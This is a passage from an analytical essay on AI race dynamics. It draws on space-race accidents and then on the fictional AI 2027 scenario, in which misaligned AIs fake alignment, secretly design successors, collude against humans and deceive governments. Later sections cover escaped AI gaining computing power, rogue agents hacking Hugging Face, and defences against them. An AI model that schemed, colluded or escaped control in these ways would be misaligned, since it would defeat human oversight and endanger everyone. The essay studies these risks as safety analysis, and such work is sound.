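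Because of the hurry, engineers added a system for escaping a failing rocket only after flight tests had begun and an explosion had killed two dogs. But in a document they signed that September, Korolev and ten colleagues set out backups for every major system and insisted that failure was unacceptable with a person on board.

Four of the first five uncrewed Vostok flights failed. One craft fired its engine in the wrong direction and stayed in orbit, one exploded soon after launch, one destroyed itself on the way down and one failed to reach orbit. Korolev's team did not put anyone aboard until two more uncrewed flights had succeeded in March 1961. Yuri Gagarin flew on 12 April.

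NASA was behind and also chose to wait. In January 1961, a rocket fault sent a Mercury capsule carrying a chimpanzee too high and too far. The chimpanzee survived, but the rocket's makers insisted on one more flight without a crew, which went well on 24 March. If Alan Shepard had been on that flight, he would have reached space 19 days before Gagarin, but he flew in May instead.

The United States had been less patient earlier in the space race, when it was also behind. In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, the United States tried to launch its own on a Vanguard rocket whose three live stages had never flown together. The rocket rose about a metre and exploded in front of television cameras. Nobody was hurt, and the low stakes may explain much of why the United States was less patient with Vanguard than with Mercury.

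### Apollo 1

By the end of 1966 the United States was ahead in the space race. NASA had flown ten crewed Gemini missions in less than two years, practising the rendezvous and docking in orbit that a Moon landing would need, while the Soviet Union had launched nobody since March 1965. But President Kennedy had promised a landing before the end of the decade, and the Apollo spacecraft was behind schedule.

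On 27 January 1967 a fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a launch rehearsal. NASA had filled their cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, and many ordinary materials burn fiercely in those conditions. The inner hatch opened inwards, so the pressure of the fire held it shut. Decades later, launch pad technician Stephen Clemmons could still hear the cries of his fellow workers as they tried to open the hatches, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Apollo’s Worst Day*. NASA had considered the rehearsal non-hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel, so no fire crew was standing by at the spacecraft.

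Warnings had come as early as December 1965, when Samuel Phillips, who ran the Apollo programme, severely criticised the spacecraft's builder for delays and poor workmanship. In 1966 the astronauts complained about the amount of flammable material in the cabin. NASA's review board later found many faults in design, manufacture and quality control.

NASA had already used pure oxygen in Mercury and Gemini because a single gas made the spacecraft lighter and simpler, so it was not a new shortcut to beat the Soviet Union in 1967. Those earlier flights had gone well, which made the danger easy to ignore. The United States had entered the race behind, and the deadline that came from the race added pressure to keep testing a craft with known faults. The fire is therefore not a clear case of risk-taking by either the leader or the country behind, although the United States was ahead by the time it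 happened.

The Soviet government also kept a relevant warning secret until 1986. In March 1961, a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, had died in a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber.

### Soyuz 1

The Soyuz program, the Soviet counterpart to Gemini and Apollo, provides the strongest evidence that falling behind leads to shortcuts. After Korolev died in January 1966, his deputy Vasily Mishin took over. The bureau launched, or tried to launch, three Soyuz craft without crews.

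| Test | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 1966 | The craft could not align itself for its return, and controllers destroyed it |
| December 1966 | The launch was aborted, and an explosion then wrecked the pad |
| February 1967 | The craft came down with a hole in its heat shield and sank in a lake |

Even the last of these flights would have killed a crew, according to RussianSpaceWeb. Mishin and most of the engineers he consulted still recommended an ambitious crewed mission instead of the obvious next step, another uncrewed test. Two crewed craft would dock, and two cosmonauts would cross from one to the other. The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, also by Siddiqi, attributes the decision mainly to the United States' lead. Leonid Brezhnev and Dmitry Ustinov, the party official who oversaw the space programme, were pressing for a flight. They also had political dates in mind. May Day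 was close, the revolution's fiftieth anniversary fell that year, and Smithsonian magazine adds that the launch would coincide with a meeting of Soviet-bloc leaders.

At a meeting on 25 March, Nikolai Kamanin, the air force general in charge of cosmonaut training, said he had full confidence in the craft, although he admitted that some cosmonauts had had doubts. Earlier that month he had told Warsaw Radio that the Apollo 1 crew died because of unnecessary haste, and that the Soviet Union was not in such a hurry.

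Vladimir Komarov took off alone on 23 April. One of the spacecraft's two solar panels failed to open and a sensor used to steer it failed, so managers cancelled the second launch and brought him back. His main parachute stuck in its container. The reserve parachute tangled with a smaller one that was still attached, and the capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometres an hour.

The official inquiry blamed a design fault, which the second part of The Space Review's *Fifty years later* describes. When the container opened at high altitude, the higher pressure in the cabin squeezed its walls inwards and trapped the parachute. None of the uncrewed flights had exposed this fault, because one craft blew up before re-entering the atmosphere, another never left the pad, and the hole in the third let the pressure equalise. Engineers also circulated an unofficial explanation that workers had left the containers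 uncovered while baking the capsule's heat protection, which made the containers' inner walls rough and sticky.

Four earlier drop tests had gone well, which investigators put down to chance. This is possible but would take some luck, since a parachute that jams half the time would pass four tests in a row only about 6% of the time. More likely, the real flight differed from the drop tests in some way that mattered, as both explanations imply. Either way, one more uncrewed flight would have had a good chance of revealing the problem. It would probably have saved Komarov, as well as the second craft's three crew members if they had flown, because their craft had the same fault.

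At least three people objected to the launch at various stages, including Ivan Prudnikov, a senior designer who wanted more tests of the heat shield, but majorities overruled them. The objectors were right that more testing was needed, though nobody had foreseen the parachute failure. Mishin denied in 1990 that deadlines had caused errors, and said that no supervisor would have approved the flight without being sure of his own system. He had an obvious reason to say so, and in the same interview he complained that officials constantly shouted at engineers to hurry.

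### The N1 Moon rocket

The Soviet Union did not commit to landing a cosmonaut on the Moon until August 1964, three years after Kennedy's promise, according to Popular Science's *This Rocket Failed to Put Soviets on the Moon*. The decision was a direct response to the Americans. Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn’t Beat Us To The Moon* reports that Korolev formally warned the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission about Apollo. Khrushchev had earlier lost enthusiasm for the project when Korolev estimated its cost at the equivalent of $40 billion.

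The N1, the Soviet rocket for the Moon landing, had 30 engines in its first stage. If each engine is 99% reliable and fails independently, the chance that all 30 work is 0.99<sup>30</sup>, or 74%, compared with 95% for the five first-stage engines of the American Saturn V. The N1 could keep flying after a few engines shut down, which improved its odds. But the independence assumption is too generous, because engines packed together shake one another and share fuel lines, and one exploding engine can wreck its neighbours. Testing engines separately can't reveal these problems.

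The Americans fired each complete Saturn V first stage on the ground before flying it, but the N1's designers never did this with their rocket. Korolev's deputy for testing, Leonid Voskresensky, had argued for a stand big enough to do it, but Korolev thought it would take too much money and time. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Mishin later confirmed that the launch pads had no equipment for such firings either. The complete first stage fired for the first time when the N1 took off in February 1969. All four launches failed, and the second rocket fell back and destroyed its pad. No crew was on board, and nobody is known to have died.

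Poverty and bad management explain at least as much of this as the race does. Siddiqi (2014), in *Fighting Each Other*, lists managerial gridlock, technological limits and economic shortages among the causes. He also discusses the feud between Korolev and Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine designer, which left the N1 without Glushko's engines. A country with more money could have hurried and still built the test stand. The test would have made little difference to who reached the Moon first. RussianSpaceWeb estimates that even if both 1969 launches had succeeded, a Soviet landing would still have been at least two years away.

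The N1 also influenced the United States, which was ahead in the race. An American satellite photographed an N1 on its pad, but the pictures couldn't show that it was only a mock-up or that the Soviet programme was many months behind. NASA says this intelligence influenced several important American decisions. In December 1968 NASA sent three men around the Moon on Apollo 8, partly because it feared that a Soviet crew might get there first. This was the first crewed flight of a Saturn V, and two engines had shut down early on the rocket's previous flight. Engineers had found and corrected the faults, and Apollo 8 went well, but NASA was taking a risk. It might have postponed the flight if it had known how far behind the Soviet programme was.

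### Whether being behind caused the shortcuts

The table compares eight projects on the factors that might explain the safety shortcuts. "Secret" means the government hid the work or any accident at the time.

| Project | Position | Deadline | Secret | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-16, 1960 | Soviet Union behind | Revolution's anniversary | Yes | about 126 |
| Mercury, 1961 | United States behind | None fixed | No | 0 |
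| Vostok, 1961 | Soviet Union ahead | Before Mercury | Yes | 0 |
| K-19, 1961 | Soviet Union behind | None known | Yes | at least 8 |
| Thresher, 1963 | United States ahead | None known | Partly | 129 |
| Apollo 1, 1967 | United States ahead | End of the decade | No | 3 |
| Soyuz 1, 1967 | Soviet Union behind | May Day | Partly | 1 |
| N1, 1969–72 | Soviet Union behind | None fixed | Yes | 0 |

About 135 people died in the projects of the side that was behind, and 132 died in those of the side that was ahead. The totals are close only because of which cases happen to be famous, but these deaths are not evidence that trailing states are more careless.

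Every deadly project by a trailing side was Soviet, so these cases can't separate the effect of being behind from that of the Soviet system. Mercury and Vostok help because the Soviet Union, usually behind, was ahead in 1961. Its behavior when ahead and when behind fits the theory fairly well. It required two good uncrewed flights before risking Gagarin when it led, but launched Komarov after three failures when it trailed. However, Korolev also took large risks while ahead. He launched the first spacewalk in March 1965 without a fully successful test flight, five days before the first crewed Gemini mission. He may have been reacting to how close the Americans were, which would fit the older race model, in which a narrow lead makes the leader hurry.

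NASA, by contrast, was more careful with Mercury, when it was behind, than with Apollo, when it was ahead. One cautious decision in 1961 doesn't establish a rule, but it shows that a trailing side can accept a delay even when the delay lets its rival get there first.

The deadlines were partly a product of the race. May Day comes every year, but Soviet leaders would have cared less about marking it with a spectacle in 1967 if Gemini had not embarrassed them. The R-16's deadline was more purely ceremonial, and an official like Nedelin might have insisted on it even if his country had been ahead. Novelty also mattered. *Thresher* led a new class, K-19 was on its first cruise, and the other fatal projects involved first launches or preparations for a first crewed flight. Leaders and followers both have to go through this early stage of a vehicle's life, which *Recurring Causes of Human Spaceflight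 Mishaps during Flight Tests and Early Operations*, a NASA study by Barth, Lilley and colleagues, treats as a subject of its own.

Secrecy probably did less to cause the first safety shortcuts than to let them be repeated. Soviet officials who hid an accident faced no public inquiry or angry legislature, and engineers elsewhere in the country might never learn what had gone wrong. In his introduction to *Rockets and People* (2011), the memoirs of Chertok, one of Korolev's deputies, Siddiqi links the costly failure of many huge Soviet projects to the lack of democratic accountability, though he adds that technological hubris was not uniquely Soviet. The U.S. Navy admitted the loss of the *Thresher* at once and changed its rules within months, but according to the U.S. Naval Institute, it kept most of the inquiry's records classified until a lawsuit forced it to begin releasing them in 2020.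 Forty years after the loss, a congressional committee investigating the breakup of the space shuttle *Columbia* asked Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan to explain SUBSAFE in public testimony (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003).

Being behind was probably a cause of the decision to launch Soyuz 1. There is good evidence of political pressure, and the skipped test is easy to identify. Being behind probably contributed to K-19's faults too. It was a smaller factor in the Nedelin disaster and in the failure of the N1, which also lacked money. In all four Soviet cases, people who wanted to slow down had nobody independent to appeal to. A trailing AI developer with outside inspectors and a free press might therefore behave more like NASA in 1961 than like Mishin's bureau in 1967. A secret military programme, whether ahead or behind, has the features that made the Soviet cases worse.

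### Who suffered from the accidents

These accidents mostly hurt the country that caused them, and usually the people working on the project. A Soviet leader who approved Soyuz 1 was risking a cosmonaut, a spacecraft and embarrassment, and might have been much more careful if a failure could have destroyed Moscow. If so, a forecast based on Cold War accidents would overestimate how much risk a trailing state would accept from an AI it believed could kill everyone, including its own leaders.

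A state also has less reason to take precautions that mainly protect foreigners. It suffers nearly all the harm when its own submarine sinks, but only part of the harm when a disaster spreads abroad. Hanford and Mayak, whose operators exposed their own neighbours to radiation, suggest that officials can discount harm to outsiders even within their own country. Whether states would take more or less care overall depends largely on whether their leaders believe in the danger. Komarov's superiors still expected his flight to succeed after three failed tests.

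Both space programmes could learn from their fatal accidents. NASA replaced the hatch, removed much of the flammable material and stopped using pure oxygen on the launch pad. Mishin's bureau enlarged the parachute container, polished its walls and flew Soyuz without a crew until it worked. Both countries waited at least 18 months before launching another crew, and resumed crewed flights in October 1968.

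## A misaligned system that arrives second in the AI 2027 scenario

Accidents in the submarine and space races mostly harmed the country that caused them. A trailing state's misaligned AI could also harm the leader, even if the leader had made its own AI safe. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional story, presented as a forecast, in which this nearly happens. It has two endings, and a misaligned Chinese system arrives second in both.

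### The size of the gap

OpenBrain is the leading American company in the story, and DeepCent is the leading Chinese one. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2. By August DeepCent is two months behind, although it has fewer chips and advances at half OpenBrain's pace.

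That autumn, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. The main argument against stopping is that DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent |
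|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | About six months |
| August to October 2027 | Two months |
| November 2027, race ending | Three months |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | None |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | Small: AI speeds up research 200-fold at OpenBrain and 150-fold at DeepCent |

The scenario's six-month lag is close to the measured lag of Chinese models in 2026. The drop to two months depends on the theft of model weights, since distillation gives a developer only part of what stolen weights would.

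A two-month lead also represents more progress once AI does the research. If AI speeds up work on algorithms 25-fold, as it does at OpenBrain in August 2027, two months bring as much progress as human researchers would make in just over four years. Installing software updates or building factories would speed up much less. A short lead could therefore leave the second system far weaker than the first and still give the world little time to prepare for the second.

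### When both systems are misaligned

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. China's leader sees evidence of misalignment and offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the American president refuses because his side is winning.

In early 2028 the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, recognises that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do in its place. The two have different aims but agree to support each other against humans. Each persuades its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons. They then propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 really serves the two misaligned systems, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

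This ending mostly supports the argument that the risk is confined to frontier developers, because Agent-5 could plausibly have seized power alone months earlier. DeepCent-2 does give Agent-5 a pretext for an arms race, and it helps Agent-5 instead of exposing it.

### When only the second is misaligned

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds a model that reasons in readable English. The new model speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead. The president then uses emergency powers to sell OpenBrain most of five American rivals' computing power. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times China's share.

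DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned, like OpenBrain's Agent-4. It can't slow down without falling further behind, and it has even fewer alignment experts than OpenBrain had. It chooses a quick fix that seems likely to work, but the fix fails. Chinese leaders in the story give in to wishful thinking, whereas the follower in GovAI's race model takes a similar risk knowingly.

By April 2028 OpenBrain has an aligned superintelligence called Safer-4, which strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats offer to prove this if China lets them examine DeepCent-2's weights, but China suspects a trick and refuses. The Americans then offer tests that China can run itself. Older Chinese models run the tests in data centres that DeepCent-2 may already control, and they find nothing wrong.

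In July DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray the Chinese government. Safer-4 agrees to give it a minority share of the resources in space, and the two design a new AI to enforce the bargain. Both countries replace their chips with ones that can run only that AI. Around 2030, AI systems help overthrow China's government.

Safer-4 detects that DeepCent-2 is misaligned but can't remove it without risking a war, because DeepCent-2 runs on a nuclear-armed state's computers and advises its army. Competition from DeepCent also makes OpenBrain less careful. Some of OpenBrain's safety researchers beg for more time to check Safer-4, but the company refuses because DeepCent is close behind. If OpenBrain had been wrong about Safer-4, it would have found out too late. In the formula for total risk, a trailing developer can raise the leader's *p* as well as its own.

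The bargain succeeds partly because DeepCent-2 cares little about Earth and accepts a smaller share because it is weaker. A system that wanted Earth's industry for itself might have been much harder to satisfy. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that at this point in the scenario they are guessing at the strategy of systems cleverer than people, which they compare to predicting a much better chess player's moves.

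### The authors' later work and a criticism

Kokotajlo and colleagues prefer the slowdown to the race but say in an appendix that they recommend neither ending. Their group has since published the plan it does recommend, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement by AI and verify that both comply, so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040. This would give the follower, as well as the leader, time to work on alignment.

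The group has also reconsidered having a single dominant American company. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* begins from the situation at the start of 2026 and gives OpenBrain two American rivals only one month behind. It also changes what happens when OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned. With rivals that close, a company that spent a few months rebuilding its model could fall to third place unless the government intervened.

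Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in 2025 that the leading AI in *AI 2027* gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argued that a world that can cure most diseases should also be much better at detecting and blocking new ones. This is a fair criticism of the scenario's race ending, although people would need defensive tools that a misaligned AI had not designed.

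### How a safe leader could protect everyone

A leader with an aligned system could use its head start to repair software, watch networks for rogue agents and acquire most of the world's chips. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, argues that AIs no cleverer than people could still defeat humanity if they outnumbered people and had more resources. The same reasoning favours the leader if it runs most of the AI copies. A rogue system with a thousandth of the leader's chips could run only about a thousandth as many copies of a similar model.

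Defenders might also face weak attacks before strong ones. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* argues that a misaligned system that expects its developer to replace it may prefer an attack with a small chance of success to certain defeat. It may also overestimate its chances. Failed attacks would be useful warnings, but a large number of attempts would still be dangerous. If twenty independent attempts each had a 5% chance of success, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeded.

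### Why defence might still fail

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that in many situations even powerful, well-behaved AGIs would fail to stop a bad one. An AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work. He gives four reasons: attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AGIs, the defenders' resources are limited, and it may be necessary to prevent bad AGIs from existing at all.

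The advantage of attack comes partly from numbers. A defender has to close every gap, while an attacker needs only one. If defenders fix each of *n* flaws with probability *r*, the chance that none remains is

$$r^n$$

If defenders have 500 flaws to fix and a 99% chance of fixing each, their chance of fixing all of them is less than 1%. However, one open flaw seldom gives an attacker lasting control of anything important. The attacker needs a series of successes, and defenders can stop it at any point if they notice in time. The attacker therefore has a greater advantage at the start of a break-in than over a long campaign.

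A good defensive AI would need access to private networks and permission to act within minutes, and people who can't verify that it is aligned have sensible reasons to refuse. In the slowdown ending, China rejects accurate American warnings about the Chinese system for much the same reason.

A rogue system can also devote all its resources to attack, while a responsible government has to keep hospitals and power stations running and avoid harming bystanders. Some attacks would be so destructive that repairing the damage afterwards would not be enough, so defenders would have to stop anyone from building a dangerous system. That could mean policing data centres in hostile countries, and the people careful enough to align an AI may be among the least willing to use it for such policing.

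Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He thinks the options that might work are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or relying on friendly AGIs that humans can't correct. The second option would give up human correction, the main protection against mistakes in the defenders' own systems.

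*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that leaders would be more forceful than this. It expects the first groups that control AGI to try something drastic, even if risky, to stop others before self-improving systems spread. The president in the slowdown ending fits this prediction, since he chooses to seek victory over China even though it might lead to war. He still ends up making a deal, because using force remains dangerous despite his willingness to do it.

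Open-weight models can also be run by people who may not try to control them. Most research on controlling AI assumes that whoever runs a system wants to keep it in check and will take basic precautions. But someone who downloads a capable model might give it money and online accounts, leave it running for weeks and never read its logs. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on the blog of *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander, argues that nobody can permanently align an open-weight model.

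Better alignment methods at the leading company would not reduce the risk from an operator who doesn't use them. But most such operators would have few chips, so the leader's advantage in computing power would help more against them than against a state.

### What defenders repaired with Mythos Preview

Defenders had a real head start in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners instead of releasing it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes what the company and about 50 partners had achieved by 22 May.

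The partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers, and repairs to those projects were much slower.

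| Stage | Serious flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Found, by Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security experts | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. If the unchecked findings are real and serious as often as the checked ones, Mythos Preview had found nearly 3,900 such flaws, and maintainers had fixed about 2% of them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counts 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws of every severity, or 6%.

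These figures come from the project's first weeks and probably make the eventual result look worse than it was. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic may have missed unannounced patches. But some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Companies were quicker to patch code they controlled, and customers using Claude Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic therefore shifts its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the fixes into use.

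A patch also protects only the people who install it. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm spread to more than 200,000 computers through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

At the measured lag of four to seven months in hacking ability, an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview would have arrived between about August and November 2026. The lead over other American companies was shorter. In July, three months after the restricted release, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face partly through flaws nobody had known about. The head start allowed some dangerous flaws to be fixed, including one in a widely used cryptography library that could have let attackers impersonate a bank's website, but it was too short to make software in general safe from the next developer's model.

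### How fast repair has to be

Suppose that defenders fix half of the remaining weaknesses every *h* months. After a lead of *L* months, the share still exposed is

$$2^{-L/h}$$

| Lead | Half fixed every month | Half fixed every 3 months | Half fixed every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 25% | 63% | 79% |
| 6 months | 2% | 25% | 50% |
| 12 months | under 0.1% | 6% | 25% |

A two-month lead like OpenBrain's leaves a lot unpatched even at the fastest of these speeds. With a six-month lead, the result depends mostly on how quickly people make and install patches. In practice, patching also tends to slow down over time, because old machines and abandoned software may never get a patch.

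Defence against disease is slower. Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and in December Britain authorised the first vaccine to complete large trials. About half the world's people were fully vaccinated by the end of 2021, nearly two years after the genome appeared. At that speed, a six-month lead would leave about 84% of people unprotected.

The comparison makes biological defence look easier than it is. Defenders can repair software before anyone attacks it, but they can't design a vaccine until they know which pathogen to expect. Better air filters, ultraviolet lamps and stocks of protective masks would work against many diseases and could be ready in advance, but they would have to reach homes and workplaces worldwide, which takes factories and labour as well as good designs.

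In the slowdown ending, Safer-3, the model before Safer-4, describes a plan for releasing mirror life as the most dangerous thing it could do. Mirror life would be made of organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules, and releasing it would probably destroy the biosphere. The Chinese system is close behind at that point, and the story doesn't show anyone building a defence. To use such a weapon, a late system might need only to survive undetected long enough to make it.

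### Responding to a rogue AI that has already spread

If prevention fails, the known emergency options are poor. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three responses to an AI that has spread around the world and poses an immediate, catastrophic threat. One actor could in principle carry out any of them alone and at short notice, but all three have uncertain prospects and could do great harm to bystanders.

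One way to try to stop a rogue AI is to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere, so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics below. An American test in 1962 knocked out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. A pulse strong enough to stop the AI could also disable hospitals and water supplies, while shielded computers might survive. If the AI were running in another nuclear power's data centres, that country could take the explosion for the start of a war.

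Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies to communicate and spread. But no single switch can turn it off, and a copy with its own data centre could keep working locally. The third option is to send a specialised AI to hunt down the rogue one. A leader with more capable AI would be best placed to do this, although it would have to trust that AI with access to a great many computers.

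Governments would also have to identify what was attacking them. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior American security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack. About a week into one game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive were responsible. Identifying the source was essential to deciding how to deal with other countries. OpenAI didn't learn that its own agents had carried out the Hugging Face attack until a week after it ended. A government that mistook a Chinese developer's runaway agents for a Chinese military attack could retaliate against people who had lost control of the agents.

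### Computing power and who controls it

A leader's share of computing power helps only to the extent that it uses it for defence. Let *C*<sub>D</sub> be the leader's computing power, *f* the fraction it spends on defence and *C*<sub>A</sub> the computing power of the misaligned system. If it takes *a* units of defence to cancel one unit of attack, defence holds when

$$\frac{f\,C_D}{C_A} > a$$

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as China. If it spent a fifth of that on defence and DeepCent-2 used all of China's for attack, the two sides would be evenly matched, and any advantage for the attacker would overcome the defence. An escaped system with 0.1% of the world's computing power would face 100 times as much devoted to defence. Defenders could then win even if attack took many times less computing power than defence. The calculation assumes that the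 attacking and defending systems are equally skilled, so a large lead in capability would improve the defenders' position.

An escaped system could also gain chips by breaking into more computers. To grow from 0.1% of the world's computing power to the 10% that China has in the scenario, it would have to double its share between six and seven times. If each doubling took a week, defenders would have about a month and a half to find it and cut it off. Early detection is almost as valuable as computing power, because the same defence becomes much less effective as the rogue system grows.

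A lead of six months or more, fast repair and a large advantage in computing power could be enough to contain a small system that escapes from a company or a private user. They would be less reliable against a system protected by a government that doesn't know it is misaligned. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest inspections and chips that report their activity, so that each country could check the other's data centres. A hidden site with 5% of a country's former computing power could do AI research only about 5% as fast as before. These checks would make a misaligned state system much easier to contain, but the trailing state would have to accept them before its AI could persuade it to refuse.
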